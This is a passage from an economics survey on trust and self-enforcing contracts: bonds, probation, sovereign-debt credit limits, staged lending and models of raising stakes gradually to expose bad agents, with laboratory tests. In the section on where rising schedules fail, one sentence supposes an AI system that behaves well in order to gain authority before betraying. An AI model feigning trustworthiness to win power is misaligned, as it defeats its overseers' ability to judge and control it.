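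Akerlof and Katz reply that such payments hardly exist. They were rare enough in 1986 that the airline TWA made news by charging trainee flight attendants 250 to 1,000 dollars for a course. Rising wages can't fully replace the payments, because new workers have not yet built up any deferred pay to lose. Dickens and colleagues add that Carmichael's reasoning would also rule out queues for minimum-wage jobs, since employers could worsen conditions until nobody wanted to queue. Data on job applications show that such queues exist. They suggest that selling jobs would make recruitment harder and seem unfair to workers.

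These replies show that an employer cannot count on recovering the premium at the start. They leave open how large actual premiums are, and Akerlof and Katz themselves call the importance of such wages an empirical question.

MacLeod and Malcomson found a different limit on bonds. In their model, a court can verify payments and whether a worker is employed, but not how well she worked or who ended the relationship. Suppose she forfeits 110 to her employer if the relationship ends. She then has 110 more to lose, but her employer has 110 more to gain by ending it. The bond changes how they share the value of continuing but doesn't increase the total, so honest work still requires that the two together gain enough from continuing.

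For this reason, the client's plan for his single large decision fails if nobody else can judge the advice. He has no further business to protect, so he would keep the adviser's 110 whatever she had told him, and she would refuse to deposit it. The bond can work only if a court or another trusted outsider can tell whether she was honest, or if the client needs a good reputation with other advisers.

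### What probation reveals

An employer who cannot obtain a bond can still delay giving a worker a secure job. During probation he can dismiss her easily while he finds out whether she is suitable. The terms can also discourage unsuitable people from applying. Suppose an applicant would earn 10 less during probation than she would elsewhere, and a permanent post afterwards is worth 40 more than her alternatives. Someone with a 90 percent chance of passing gains 26 on average by applying, and someone with a 20 percent chance loses 2.

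The prospect of a permanent post also gives people on probation a reason to behave well, whether or not they intend to shirk later, and this makes it harder to learn what they are like. Probation is therefore much less reliable as a test of motives than as a test of ability, since a lack of ability is hard to hide. Riphahn and Thalmaier (1999), in *Behavioral Effects of Probation Periods*, looked for this temporary good behavior in German data on absence from work and found that, among white-collar and public-sector workers, absence jumped as soon as probation ended.

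Ichino and Riphahn studied 545 men and 313 women whom a large Italian bank hired between January 1993 and February 1995, nearly all for entry-level posts. They summarised the study in *Absenteeism and employment protection* (2004) and published it in full as *The Effect of Employment Protection on Worker Effort* (2005). For the first twelve weeks, the bank could dismiss these employees at will. After that, Italian law gave them some of the strongest protection against dismissal in the developed world.

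Ichino and Riphahn counted the days of absence attributed to illness among 858 workers in their first 52 weeks. The workers missed 0.68 percent of working time during probation and 1.50 percent afterwards, or about 1.8 and 3.9 days a year at five days a week. All 858 appear in the data for the whole year, so a change in who was working there cannot explain the rise. The rise remained after the researchers allowed for the season, the workers' personal characteristics, the branch and any steady trend over time. It was clearest among men.

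The result fits the view that people behaved better while they could lose their jobs. But some of the extra absence may not have been shirking, because people may have come to work ill during probation and stayed at home once their jobs were secure. Absence is also minor compared with fraud, and it was low even after probation. Ichino and Riphahn caution that workers may find it easier to avoid absence for three months than for a whole career.

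Evidence from Chicago's public schools covers a longer period. From 2004, head teachers could dismiss staff with less than five years' experience for any reason, without the usual documentation and hearings. In a paper also titled *The Effect of Employment Protection on Worker Effort*, Jacob found that the change reduced teachers' annual absences by about 10 percent.

Long service does not remove the effect of job security either. German public employees become almost impossible to dismiss once they are forty and have worked for fifteen years, which gives their employers far longer to observe them than any ordinary probation. Ichino and Riphahn found that these protected workers missed about 5.8 percent of their working time, compared with about 4.2 percent in the private sector, after adjusting for age, health, education and type of job. People who choose public employment may differ in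 other ways, but protected workers were also absent more than other public employees.

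## Credit limits set by what the borrower would lose

A bank that lends to a foreign government can seldom enforce the debt in court. The borrower's own courts may refuse the case, courts in the bank's country often treat a foreign state as immune, and a bank that wins still has to find assets to seize. In *Poor-Country Borrowing in Private Financial Markets and the Repudiation Issue*, Eaton and Gersovitz (1981) reasoned that a country that refuses to pay loses access to later loans, so banks can safely lend only as much as the country would repay to keep that access. The credit limit is therefore a stake cap that keeps the temptation (the sum due) below the continuation value (access to future loans).

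Future loans are worth most to a country whose income swings from year to year, because it can borrow after a bad harvest and repay after a good one. Write L for its income in a bad year, H for its income in a good year and b for the loan, on which it pays 5 percent interest. Suppose that good and bad years alternate, that the country has no other way to even out its spending, and that a given percentage change in spending always matters equally to it. It then repays as long as

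ln H − ln(H − 1.05b) ≤ δ[ln(L + b) − ln L].

The left-hand side is what the country gives up by repaying in a good year. The right-hand side is what it gains from the next loan in the bad year that follows. This two-year cycle then repeats, so if repaying is worthwhile in one cycle, it is worthwhile in all of them.

Banks can safely lend more to a country that needs credit more, because losing credit would hurt it more. With δ at 0.9 and incomes of 80 and 120, the largest safe loan is about 24, which covers the 22 or so that the country would choose to borrow. With incomes of 90 and 110, it would like to borrow about 12, but the limit is only about 4.5. With incomes of 95 and 105, banks cannot safely lend it anything.

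Such a limit works only for a country that expects to borrow again. A country that will grow richer and stop borrowing has nothing to lose once its net repayments begin, and banks that foresee this will not lend to it. Charging defaulters a higher interest rate does not deter default either, because a country that does not intend to repay can ignore the rate and keep the new loan too. Each bank also needs to know what the country owes to all the others, because a country's temptation to default depends on its total debt.

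Eaton, Gersovitz and Stiglitz (1986), in *The Pure Theory of Country Risk*, reduce the argument to one formula. If default brings a penalty P one period later and the interest rate is i, a loan is safe only if it is smaller than P/(1 + i). Without a penalty, banks would not lend, so there would be no defaults. Actual incomes are less predictable than the formula assumes, and countries do default. At the end of 1935, after years of depression, Latin American borrowers were behind on interest for 77 percent of the dollar loans that Americans held. Eaton and Gersovitz point out that banks could prevent defaults by lending only what a country would repay even after a run of bad years, but that might be very little. If banks instead postpone repayment in bad years, they have to be able to tell bad luck from bad management.

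### A limit that rises with the borrower's share

The country's credit limit is the same in every bad year, but a new firm's limit can grow. Albuquerque and Hopenhayn (2004), in *Optimal Lending Contracts and Firm Dynamics*, studied an entrepreneur with no money of her own. She needs a loan to set up a business and further loans of working capital to run it, and at any time she could run off with the working capital. In their simplest example, the capital advanced in period t is worth k<sub>t</sub> to her if she takes it, and her share of the firm's future profits is worth V<sub>t</sub> if she stays. The lender can therefore advance no more than her share:

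k<sub>t</sub> ≤ V<sub>t</sub>.

She would lose her share at the moment she left, so there is no delay to discount.

Suppose a shop costs 28.2 to fit out and can sell up to 100 of stock per period. Each unit of stock brings in 1.2 at the end of the period. With interest at 10 percent, 1.1 of this repays the loan for the stock and 0.1 is profit. With 100 of stock, the shop would earn 10 every period, and those profits are worth 100 today. The lender has to recover the 28.2, which leaves the owner a share worth 71.8. If the lender gave her 100 of stock on the first day, she would gain more by disappearing with it than by keeping her share of the shop.

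He therefore starts her with 62.1 of stock and puts all the early profit towards fitting-out costs. Since she draws nothing out, each period brings her own profits one period closer, and her share grows at the rate of interest. The stock can grow at the same rate.

| Period | Stock advanced | Value of the owner's share | Still owed for the fitting-out |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 62.1 | 62.1 | 28.2 |
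| 2 | 68.3 | 68.3 | 24.8 |
| 3 | 75.1 | 75.1 | 20.5 |
| 4 | 82.6 | 82.6 | 15.0 |
| 5 | 90.9 | 90.9 | 8.3 |
| 6 | 100 | 100 | 0 |

By the start of period 6, she has paid for the fitting-out and the shop has reached full size. She still borrows the stock each period, but now keeps the profit of 10. This stream of profits is worth exactly as much as the stock she could steal.

The first 62.1 is safe only because the later limits are higher. If the lender planned to keep the stock at 62.1 for good, the shop would earn 6.21 a period, worth 62.1 in total. After the cost of the fitting-out, the owner's share would be worth 33.9, less than the stock, so she would take the stock on the first day. No constant amount of stock is safe in this example, because a smaller stock would reduce the value of the shop along with the temptation, as happened with the adviser on commission. Albuquerque and Hopenhayn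 criticise models that set the credit limit by a fixed rule, because today's limit depends on the borrower's share, which depends on how much she will be able to borrow later.

The repayment schedule matters too. If the lender let the owner skip her first payment, she would start period 2 with 74.5 in hand from sales and a share worth only 68.3, so she would leave. Even with growth, a lender could recover at most about 35 from this shop. If the fitting-out cost 50, the owner would have to put in about 15 of her own money, even though the shop would be worth 100 at full size.

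### Why the agent's rewards come late

In *Foreign Direct Investment and the Risk of Expropriation*, Thomas and Worrall (1990) found a similar path for a foreign company whose host government can seize its output. Between 1960 and 1976, governments in 76 poorer countries forced at least 1,535 foreign firms to give up their holdings.

The company could invest the same amount every year and pay the government a constant share of the profits. If the government would then rather seize the output, the company has to invest less. But it can do better by postponing some of the government's share. At 10 percent interest, a government that cares only about present value is equally content with 10 now or 11 in a year, so postponing the payment with interest doesn't change its temptation to seize the output today. As the payment approaches, the government has more to lose by doing so, and the company,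 which started with a low investment, can safely raise it.

Ray (2002), in *The Time Structure of Self-Enforcing Agreements*, proved that this pattern is very general. In his model, the principal must honour the agreement for the current period but may refuse to make another, while the agent can break even the current one. He considered self-enforcing agreements that are efficient, meaning that no other self-enforcing agreement would be better for one side without being worse for the other. Where temptation limits what the two can achieve, every such agreement reaches the phase that is best for the agent within a finite number of periods.

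To see why, suppose an agreement always left the principal some of the gains. He could promise the agent slightly more next period and still find it worth continuing. She would then have more to lose, so he could entrust her with more today, and the extra output would more than pay for the promise. Both sides would gain, so the original agreement was not efficient. If the agent's income cannot fall below zero in any period, the gains take several periods to shift to her. In Ray's credit example, loans grow while the lender takes nearly everything they produce. The loans then level off, and the lender earns only the ordinary rate of interest, as he does in the shop from period 6. A borrower with enough bargaining power would start in this later phase, while a lender with more power would prolong the growth phase.

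Thomas and Worrall (2010) note in *Dynamic Relational Contracts with Credit Constraints* that late rewards are less effective if the agent is more impatient than the principal. A government that discounts the future at 20 percent a year wants 12 next year for giving up 10 now, but the company gains only enough from the delay to pay 11.

They also tempt the principal to replace the agent. When payoffs are transferable, the principal's profit in Ray's model rises throughout the early phase and then drops to zero, so he would like an excuse to replace the agent just before the drop, as an employer might dismiss a worker just before her high-wage years. Ray acknowledges that this puts the principal's credibility in question. Albuquerque and Hopenhayn avoid the problem by assuming that the whole contract binds the lender.

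### Taking large early orders and leaving

So far, the principal has known how profitable the relationship is for the agent. *A Theory of Contracts with Limited Enforcement* (Martimort, Semenov and Stole, 2015) studies a buyer who does not know whether a seller's costs are high or low. A low-cost seller could claim to have high costs to charge more. To get her to tell the truth, the buyer offers her generous pay for reporting low costs and filling large orders.

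This offer also attracts high-cost sellers. Such a seller would lose money if she filled these orders forever, but she can claim to have low costs, collect the generous payments for a while and then break the contract. Martimort and colleagues call this strategy "take-the-money-and-run". Courts do not prevent it, because they limit the damages a seller has to pay.

The buyer can protect himself by starting with smaller orders and holding back part of the pay, then increasing both the orders and the pay. A high-cost seller who pretends to have low costs takes little with her if she leaves early, and if she stays, she has to bear her high costs while she waits for the better pay. After enough periods, pretending loses its appeal and the terms can stay constant. By then, the low-cost seller is producing the efficient amount. Part of what the buyer gives up for this protection is trade with sellers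 who admit to high costs, whose orders stay permanently smaller than they would be if courts enforced contracts perfectly.

Martimort and colleagues apply the model to construction, where a builder often needs money in advance for materials and subcontractors. In return, clients may demand a bond that pays them if the builder fails to deliver. Critics of the original Channel Tunnel contracts objected that too much of the payment came early. This example illustrates the risk of paying early but doesn't test the model, because a builder may need early payments for honest reasons. In the model, orders that grow over time keep high-cost sellers from accepting terms meant for others. Principals may also start small and raise the stakes gradually for a separate reason, to learn about an agent's motives.

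### When the borrower can save elsewhere

Bulow and Rogoff (1989), in *Sovereign Debt*, raised the most damaging objection to the idea that countries repay to keep their access to credit. A country shut out of borrowing may still be able to save, starting with the money it refuses to repay.

If the country with incomes of 80 and 120 borrowed 20 in the last bad year and now owes 21, it could refuse to pay, deposit about 19 in a foreign bank at 5 percent, and spend the remaining 2 or so now. In the next bad year it would withdraw 20, the amount it would otherwise have borrowed. In the following good year it would owe nothing and would again deposit about 19 instead of repaying 21. Default therefore makes it about 2 better off in every good year and no worse off in any bad year. The same plan works for a loan of any size, so the credit limit of 24 falls to zero.

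When harvests fail at random, savings alone may not be enough, but the country could buy insurance from a foreign insurer that would pay out if the harvest failed. The insurer would not need to trust the country, because the country would pay in advance. Albuquerque and Hopenhayn summarise the result that if a country that defaults can still save at the market rate and buy fairly priced insurance, lenders can recover only as much as the country would lose from the direct penalties for default, so without such penalties there is no lending.

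The earlier calculation compared the money the country would keep by not repaying with the harm of facing every later bad year without help. That harm was real, but the country could avoid it for less than it owed.

### Penalties, collateral and blocked savings

Bulow and Rogoff concluded that lending to small countries must rest on direct sanctions. If creditors could impose a cost of 10.5 on a country that defaulted after a year, they could safely lend it 10 at 5 percent interest, whatever it did with its savings. For instance, banks can refuse to process a defaulter's payments or to finance its trade. Eaton and Gersovitz cite reports that Iran had such difficulties in the autumn of 1979. They expect countries that depend heavily on trade to have higher credit limits.

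However, creditors may not be able to use the whole threat. In Bulow and Rogoff's *A Constant Recontracting Model of Sovereign Debt* (1986), heavily indebted countries bargain their repayments down, and the power to threaten harsher penalties may not benefit lenders at all. A sanction also loses its force once it has been used. Thomas and Worrall describe how Sri Lanka nationalised the oil distribution facilities of several American companies in 1962. The United States suspended its aid the next year, and Sri Lanka, with nothing further to lose, then nationalised almost all the other petroleum marketing facilities.

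Collateral is even less use between countries. Eaton and colleagues point out that a creditor cannot seize collateral that stays in the borrowing country. A country that moves the collateral abroad usually loses the use of it, so a fully secured loan brings the country no benefit. Within a country, where lenders can seize assets, collateral can also make reputation more effective. *Collateral and Reputation in a Model of Strategic Defaults* (Lukyanov, 2023) studies a borrower who can pledge an asset such as a house. When the asset's price falls below the debt, a dishonest borrower is tempted to default and give up the asset, so repaying is a sign of honesty and earns better terms later. For some asset prices, a borrower who would not borrow on collateral or reputation alone is willing to borrow when she has both.

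Chen and Golab (2026), in *Credit Limits beyond Full Collateralization in Decentralized Micropayments*, describe a system for small digital payments in which buyers can owe more than their deposits if they would lose enough future credit by defaulting. This is the general no-defection condition, with the deposit as the bond and the value of future credit as the continuation value. The system caps each buyer's debt and settles accounts every four hours, and it depends on everyone being able to see who has paid.

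The remaining reply to Bulow and Rogoff is that a defaulter may have nowhere safe to save. Eaton and Gersovitz note that creditors may be able to confiscate its foreign assets, which could leave it with gold that earns no interest. In the example, the country would still gain by defaulting even if it could save only in gold, because it would put aside 20 in a good year instead of repaying 21. Exclusion from credit would begin to hurt if creditors were likely to seize the gold, or if bad years were so irregular that the country had to leave a large reserve idle for long periods. The reply is therefore strongest when creditors can seize a defaulter's savings, but creditors who can do that also have a direct sanction.

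How much the principal can entrust to the agent thus depends on what she can do after defecting. If the shop's owner could sell stolen stock for only 80 percent of its value, the lender could start her with about 88 instead of 62.1. Better alternatives lower the limit. The adviser's stake cap, for example, fell from 90 to 36 when a rival client raised what she could earn elsewhere. In *Consumption and Investment When Welfare Floors Change over Time*, Ha, Jeon and Kim (2026) modelled households that can abandon a financial arrangement and live on part of their earnings, and found that households can borrow less when this option is more attractive.

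## Starting small and raising the stakes

The shop's lender knew what the owner wanted, so he could raise her credit as fast as her share of the business grew. A principal who does not know the agent's motives starts small for a different reason, hoping that a bad agent will reveal her motives while the stakes are low. But she can see that larger stakes are coming, and she may behave well until they arrive.

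### An enemy who behaves like a friend

Sobel modelled an adviser who is either a friend, who wants what her client wants, or an enemy, who wants the opposite. Both would claim to be friends, so the client has to judge her by what she does. In each period, chance determines how important the client's question is. An enemy who misleads him loses his trust once he finds out, so she waits for a question important enough to justify losing it.

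Suppose that 49 questions in 50 are minor and that δ is 0.9. An enemy would gain 10 by misleading the client on a minor question, 100 on a major one, and nothing by answering honestly. When a minor question comes up, the chance to mislead the client on a later major one is worth about 15 to her today, more than the 10 she would gain now, so she answers honestly and waits. On average, she will answer 49 minor questions honestly before the first major one.

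The client learns nothing from those 49 answers. A good answer to a major question would show that she is a friend, but he would have to rely on her to find out. In the example, he always follows her advice. If he were warier on major questions, she would gain less by waiting for one and might betray him sooner.

A bad agent's patience can benefit the principal. Salonen and Wiberg (1987), in *Reputation Pays*, describe a board that fills a post in each of five periods. A safe candidate is worth 0.5 to the board per period. A second candidate is worth 1 if she follows the policy the board wants and 0 if she follows the opposite one. The board thinks there is a one in three chance that she shares its preferences, so it would choose the safe candidate if there were only one period.

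Over five periods, the board does better by starting with the second candidate. If she disagrees with the board, she still follows its policy for the first three periods because she values being reappointed. In the fourth period she follows it with probability one half, and in the fifth she does as she likes. After three good periods, the board's estimate of the probability that she agrees with it is still one in three, and a fourth raises it only to one in two. Still, the board can expect about 4.2 in total, compared with 2.5 from the safe candidate. If it knew her preferences from the start, it could expect only about 3.3, because a candidate it knew to be hostile would have no reputation to protect.

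In both examples, the principal does not control the stakes. Sobel also described a loan model in which a lender chooses the size of each loan and a borrower, who may be a friend or an enemy, decides whether to default. In equilibrium, the loans grow gradually. If the next loan were much larger, an enemy would repay the current one to get it, and the lender would learn nothing from her repayment.

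### How fast the stakes can rise

Hua and Watson work out how gradually the stakes have to rise. In their model, an agent trusted at level α, where 1 means full stakes, earns αΔ by cooperating or αx by betraying. A bad agent, whose x is above Δ/(1 − δ), will betray at some point, and the principal wants her to do it early.

If a bad agent betrays in period t, she gets α<sub>t</sub>x. If she cooperates once more and betrays in the next period, she gets α<sub>t</sub>Δ now and α<sub>t+1</sub>x a period later. Betraying now is at least as good when

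α<sub>t</sub>x ≥ α<sub>t</sub>Δ + δα<sub>t+1</sub>x,

which rearranges to

α<sub>t+1</sub>/α<sub>t</sub> ≤ (x − Δ)/(δx).

The right-hand side is the growth limit. If the stakes rise faster than this, a bad agent waits. With Δ = 1 and δ = 0.9, agents with x up to 10 are good. For a bad agent with x = 20, the limit is 19/18, so the stakes can grow by about 5.6 percent a period.

| Gain from betrayal at full stakes (x) | Fastest growth per period | Periods from a tenth of full stakes to full stakes |
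|---|---|---|
| 11 | 1.0% | 230 |
| 12 | 1.9% | 126 |
| 20 | 5.6% | 43 |
| 50 | 8.9% | 28 |
| 100 | 10.0% | 25 |

The agents with the least to gain from betrayal are the hardest to expose. If the stakes rise by 5.6 percent a period, an agent with x = 50 betrays at once, while one with x = 12 cooperates and waits. Hua and Watson prove that agents with more to gain never betray later than agents with less to gain, under any schedule of stakes.

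The limit on how fast the stakes can rise also depends on the agent's patience. It is always below 1/δ, so the stakes have to rise more slowly than she discounts the future. If she discounts by 5 percent a year and the stakes rise by at least that much, she will put off any betrayal until they stop rising, however much she would gain from it. Many people's responsibilities at work grow faster than 5 percent a year, so their good conduct during the rise is weak evidence about their motives, unless they expect to leave soon for other reasons, which would make them less patient.

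A principal could instead keep the stakes at a tenth for a long trial period and then move straight to full stakes. An agent with x = 20 would get 2 by betraying on the first day, while waiting would be worth 0.1 + 0.9 × 20 = 18.1 if full stakes were one period away. She would still prefer to wait if full stakes were 27 periods away, so the trial would have to last 28. This is shorter than the 43 periods of gradual growth, but gradual growth is better for honest agents and their principals because the stakes are well above a tenth for most of that time. An honest relationship is worth about 1.9 to each side with gradual growth and about 1.5 with the long trial.

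### Cooperation when most agents are bad

In *Starting Small and Commitment*, Watson (1999) studied partners who choose the stakes together but decide separately whether to betray. He found that good partners can cooperate by starting with small stakes, however pessimistic they are about each other at first. This is surprising because one might expect someone who is almost certain that a partner is bad to avoid that partner altogether.

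Suppose one adviser in ten is good and the other nine have x = 20. At full stakes, the client gains 1 from each honest period and loses 10 from a betrayal. If he starts at full stakes, the bad advisers betray him at once. He has a one in ten chance of honest service worth 10 in total and a nine in ten chance of losing 10, so he expects to lose 8. If he keeps every stake at a tenth of the full level, the bad advisers still betray him at once, but he expects to lose only 0.8.

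Now suppose he can commit to a schedule that starts at about 34 percent of full stakes and rises by slightly more than 5.6 percent a period, reaching full stakes after twenty periods. The bad advisers wait for full stakes, so until then everyone serves him honestly, which is worth about 4.4 to him today. He still expects to lose 8 at full stakes, but because that loss is twenty periods away, it counts for only about 1 today. Overall, he gains about 3.4. If only one adviser in a hundred were good, he would still gain about 3.2.

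With this schedule, the client does not find out which advisers are good before the stakes are high. He profits because bad advisers work honestly for twenty periods in the hope of a large gain. Nine times in ten, he is then betrayed at full stakes, so the schedule is of no use to a client who could not survive a loss of 10. Hua and Watson report that a principal does best with a schedule like this, where every bad agent waits to betray him, if he would lose less from a betrayal than any bad agent would gain.

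In Watson's model, where either partner may betray the other, the best schedules instead separate good partners from bad ones quickly. Waiting is riskier for a bad partner in this case, because the other partner may betray first.

### Speeding up and stalling

The client may not keep to his schedule. When it reaches full stakes, he expects to lose 8, so he would rather repeat the previous period's stakes or stop. If the advisers foresee this, the bad ones have less reason to wait, and the plan fails.

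The opposite kind of schedule raises the stakes so slowly that every bad adviser betrays the client in the first period. If an adviser behaves well in that period, the client is sure that she is good and would like to go straight to full stakes. But a bad adviser who expects him to do this will behave well in the first period too. The slow schedule works only if the client sticks to it even after he is convinced that he no longer needs it.

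Hua and Watson look for schedules that the principal would not want to change at any point, either by repeating a stage or by skipping some. On these schedules, only some of the bad agents betray in each period, beginning with those who have the most to gain. The principal becomes more confident each time the agent cooperates, but he is willing to wait because he keeps some doubt until the stakes are close to their maximum. The growth rate of the stakes falls over time because the bad agents who remain are the ones who would wait for even a small increase.

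When the periods are very short, only one such schedule remains. Write q for the chance that the agent is good, r for the discount rate and c for what a betrayal at full stakes costs the principal. Each time 1 percent of the remaining agents betray and leave, the stakes rise by about 1 + rc percent. They reach full size when only the good agents are left, so the starting level has to be

α<sub>0</sub> = q<sup>1 + rc</sup>.

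If r is 0.1 and c is 1, the principal starts at about 30 percent of full stakes when one agent in three is good and at about 17 percent when one in five is. In Hua and Watson's example, with bad types spread evenly between about 10 and 30, the stakes take about 83 units of time to reach their full level in the first case and 149 in the second. If r is a yearly rate, these units are years, so both periods are longer than a working life. The stakes rise this slowly because some of the bad agents are almost good, and the stakes can hardly rise while those agents remain.

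As long as some agents are good, the stakes start above zero, so cooperation is still possible, but it may be worth very little. At every stage, the principal expects to gain as much as he would from an honest agent if the stakes stayed at their current level forever. Suppose the client in the earlier example can revise his plans at any time. With c = 10 and one adviser in ten good, he would start at about 1 percent of full stakes and take about 90 periods to reach 100 percent. The relationship would be worth about 0.1 to him, compared with 3.4 if he could bind himself to a schedule.

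Watson (1999) had reached a similar conclusion in *Starting small and renegotiation* for two partners who are unsure of each other. If they can renegotiate as they learn, and what they would agree to meets a strong condition, the only equilibrium is one in which they start small. The result depends on who controls changes to the stakes, and Hua and Watson give that control to the principal. If the agent had it, the stakes would start higher and rise so that the principal expected no gain until all the bad agents had gone.

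Park (2022), in *Essays on The Theory of Bargaining and Economics of Matching Platforms*, includes joint work with Robert Trager on adversaries who bargain over something while they build trust. The bargaining prevents their actions from ever fully revealing their motives. Park and Trager find that the two sides do better by building trust more slowly, and that bargaining can even help them when they trust each other very little at the start.

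Hua and Watson suggest that their model describes venture capitalists, who fund a new firm in stages and can stop if the founder diverts the money. In industries that outsiders find hard to judge, the model predicts smaller first investments and a longer wait before the firm goes public. Hua and Watson cite two studies of staged financing that fit this prediction. But investors also fund firms in stages to find out whether the product works, and would do so even if they trusted every founder completely.

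### Agents who can leave and start again

So far, a betrayal has ended the agent's prospects. Hua and Watson describe a 1996 model by Ghosh and Ray in which people can leave a partner at any time and find a new one who knows nothing about their past. Some people are myopic and care only about the present. The others care about the future but might still cheat one partner after another if each trusted them fully from the first day.

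Starting small solves both problems. Low stakes in the first period limit what a myopic partner can take, and her betrayal ends the relationship before the stakes rise. Starting small also punishes a patient partner who cheats, because she has to start again at low stakes with her next partner.

Suppose an established client brings an adviser a net 10 a period, and she could replace him at once. If a new client brought her 10 from the start, her stake cap would be zero. If any new client brought her only 2 in the first period, starting again would cost her 8 next period, which is worth 7.2 today. With g = 1, her cap would also be 7.2. If the low-stakes phase lasted ten periods, her cap with the established client would be about 47.

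New partners are this cautious because nobody wants to begin at high stakes with a stranger who may be myopic. If everyone were known to be patient, two people who had just met would both gain by skipping the low-stakes phase, and a cheat could count on starting at high stakes with her next partner. This caution also burdens honest people who change partners for innocent reasons, because they have to prove themselves again.

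### When the doubt is about ability

A small first order can also show whether a supplier can do the work. Rauch and Watson (1999), in *Starting Small in an Unfamiliar Environment*, studied a buyer from a rich country looking for a supplier in a poorer one. Neither side knows whether a large project would succeed. Each time the buyer finds a supplier, he can invest in the large project at once, place a trial order or go back to searching.

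Suppose the buyer's project requires an unrecoverable investment of 60 and has a 40 percent chance of succeeding, in which case it brings in 200. Going back to search is worth 9 to him, and δ is 0.9. If he invests at once, he can expect 0.4 × 200 − 60 + 0.6 × 9 = 25.4. A trial order costs 10 and reveals by the next period whether the project would succeed. He then invests only if it would, and can expect 0.4 × 0.9 × (200 − 60) + 0.6 × 9 − 10 = 45.8, so he should start small.

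If the chance of success were 90 percent, the buyer would do better to invest at once, because a trial would mostly cause delay. At 5 percent, he should look for another supplier. In general, Rauch and Watson find that trials work best with suppliers who have middling prospects. Trials are also more attractive when the project is riskier for the same expected return, and when new suppliers are costly to find, because a buyer with few alternatives loses less by spending time on a trial.

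The buyer can move straight from the trial order to the full project, because an incompetent supplier cannot choose to perform well in the trial and fail later. The growth limit applies only when the agent can choose how to behave. But the trial has to resemble the full project, or success in the trial is weak evidence that the supplier can handle the larger job. Rauch and Watson note that a buyer learns more if he sends engineers to the supplier's plant, and in their model he chooses how much to spend on learning. He should spend more when the project is more valuable, because he then loses more in each period without an answer.

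They also find that partnerships that began with a trial and then succeeded should last at least as long as those that began with the full project. This is a selection effect. Buyers use trials for risky projects, which are worth attempting only if success would pay very well, so a buyer whose risky project succeeds has less reason to replace his supplier. A comparison of actual partnerships could therefore show that those that started small lasted longer, even if starting small did nothing to strengthen them.

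Trials for ability can also reinforce honesty. In an extension of the model, a supplier whose project has succeeded can still gain by cutting her effort, but this ends the relationship and forces her to look for another buyer. Suppose an honest relationship is worth 100 to her, she can find a new buyer at once, and half of all new projects succeed. If new buyers invest immediately, starting again is valuable enough that any gain above 18 will tempt her to cut her effort. If they begin with trials that have a 50% chance of producing a result each period, only a gain above 42 will tempt her. Each buyer's caution towards new suppliers therefore lets other buyers monitor their established suppliers less closely.

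### Where a rising schedule fails

Hua and Watson assume that the agent's pay and her gain from betrayal both grow in proportion to the stakes. Small tasks can expose a bad agent only because they also pay little. If an adviser with x = 20 received a flat fee of 1 per period, the relationship would be worth 10 to her even when she handled almost nothing. At a tenth of full stakes, betrayal would gain her 2 and lose her 10, so she would be honest even if the client never raised the stakes. Betrayal would be worthwhile only above half of full stakes. To learn about her earlier, the client would have to pay her less while her tasks were small.

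The gain from betrayal may also grow faster than the stakes. One large decision might give the agent lasting control over the principal's affairs, so that she could keep the gain without fear of losing the relationship. Suppose betrayal is worth 19 to her at 95 percent of full stakes and 40 at full stakes. Waiting one period for the 40 is worth about 37 to her today, so she passes up the 19. A schedule based on her gains at low stakes would then raise the stakes too quickly and give her a reason to wait. An AI system that behaved well in order to gain authority might face a similar choice.

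The stakes also need a maximum, and the agent has to know that they will stop there. If they kept rising by 6 percent a period, an agent with x = 20 would always have a reason to wait one more period before betraying, and her good conduct, however long it lasted, would not be evidence that she was trustworthy. Once the stakes stop rising, she has no higher stakes to wait for. Even a fixed maximum may not identify every bad agent in a reasonable time. Hua and Watson find that if some bad agents are only just bad, the process never finishes, because in every period a few of them have yet to betray.

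An agent who passes the whole schedule can be trusted only with stakes up to that maximum. A single question with a higher stake can still tempt her, as a stake of 200 tempted the adviser whose stake cap was 90.

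## Tests in laboratories, export trade and lending

Economists have tested in experiments with students whether people behave well while they wait for larger stakes, and whether principals gain by raising the stakes in steps. Hua and Watson cite three such experiments in support of starting small, but in one nobody could gain by betraying the others, and in another people sometimes did better with an all-or-nothing choice.

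### A fixed stake split over two stages

In *Building rational cooperation on their own*, Andreoni, Kuhn and Samuelson (2018) studied pairs of students who played a prisoner's dilemma twice. Each player had 10 tokens in total, split between the two stages. In each stage, she could keep her tokens or give them all to her partner, who received three times as many. If the split was 4 and 6, she could keep 4 or give her partner 12 in the first stage, and keep 6 or give her partner 18 in the second. A pair earned 20 if both kept everything and 60 if both gave everything.

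Nothing follows the second stage, so a player who cares only about money keeps her tokens in it, whatever happened before. The experiment therefore depends on people who will cooperate if they think their partner probably will. Moving tokens to the second stage makes it less risky to cooperate in the first, and gives selfish players a reason to cooperate there so that their partners will trust them later. But if too many tokens are in the second stage, more players defect there, and a partner's cooperation in the first stage is weaker evidence that she will cooperate again.

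In 2006, Andreoni and Samuelson reported on 1,100 of these games in which a computer randomly chose how to split the tokens between the two stages. For the later study, 44 students played another 440 games in which both players named the split they wanted and the computer used one of the two. In both sets of games, pairs earned the most when about a third of the tokens were in the first stage and two-thirds in the second.

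The players had to learn to start small. Over the first six games, 61 percent of them put more tokens, on average, in the first stage than in the second, and 36 percent did the reverse. By the last six of the twenty games, 54 percent were starting small and 36 percent were starting large. In a separate session of forty games with 22 students, the share who started small rose from 45 to 64 percent.

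In the last ten of the twenty games, pairs earned about 26.9 tokens when the players chose the split and 24.4 when the computer did. This was partly because players avoided some bad splits. But even when the split was roughly even, pairs earned about 19 percent more if a player had chosen it. Andreoni and colleagues suggest that players took a balanced split as a sign of good intentions, though the people who chose such splits may also have been more cooperative to begin with. Full cooperation would have earned each pair 40 tokens more than no cooperation, but pairs gained only about 7 when players chose the split and about 4 when the computer did.

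### Graded trust and all-or-nothing trust

In *Building trust* (2021), Kartal, Müller and Tremewan tested starting small in relationships with no fixed end, using 684 students in Vienna and Konstanz. In each round, a sender (the principal) chose how far to trust a receiver (the agent), who then either returned the trust or defaulted. After each round, the relationship had a 75 percent chance of continuing. The payoffs in the basic version were as follows:

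| Trust | Sender and receiver if she returns it | Sender and receiver if she defaults |
|---|---|---|
| None | 24 and 15 | 24 and 15 |
| Low | 32 and 22 | 20 and 42 |
| Medium | 44 and 36 | 12 and 72 |
| High | 56 and 42 | 0 and 80 |

With no trust, the receiver has no decision to make. Her payoffs also shrank from round to round, giving her a discount factor of 0.5. At high trust, she would gain 38 by defaulting and then lose 27 in each later round. Those later losses, discounted, total only 27 today, so a receiver who cares only about money defaults.

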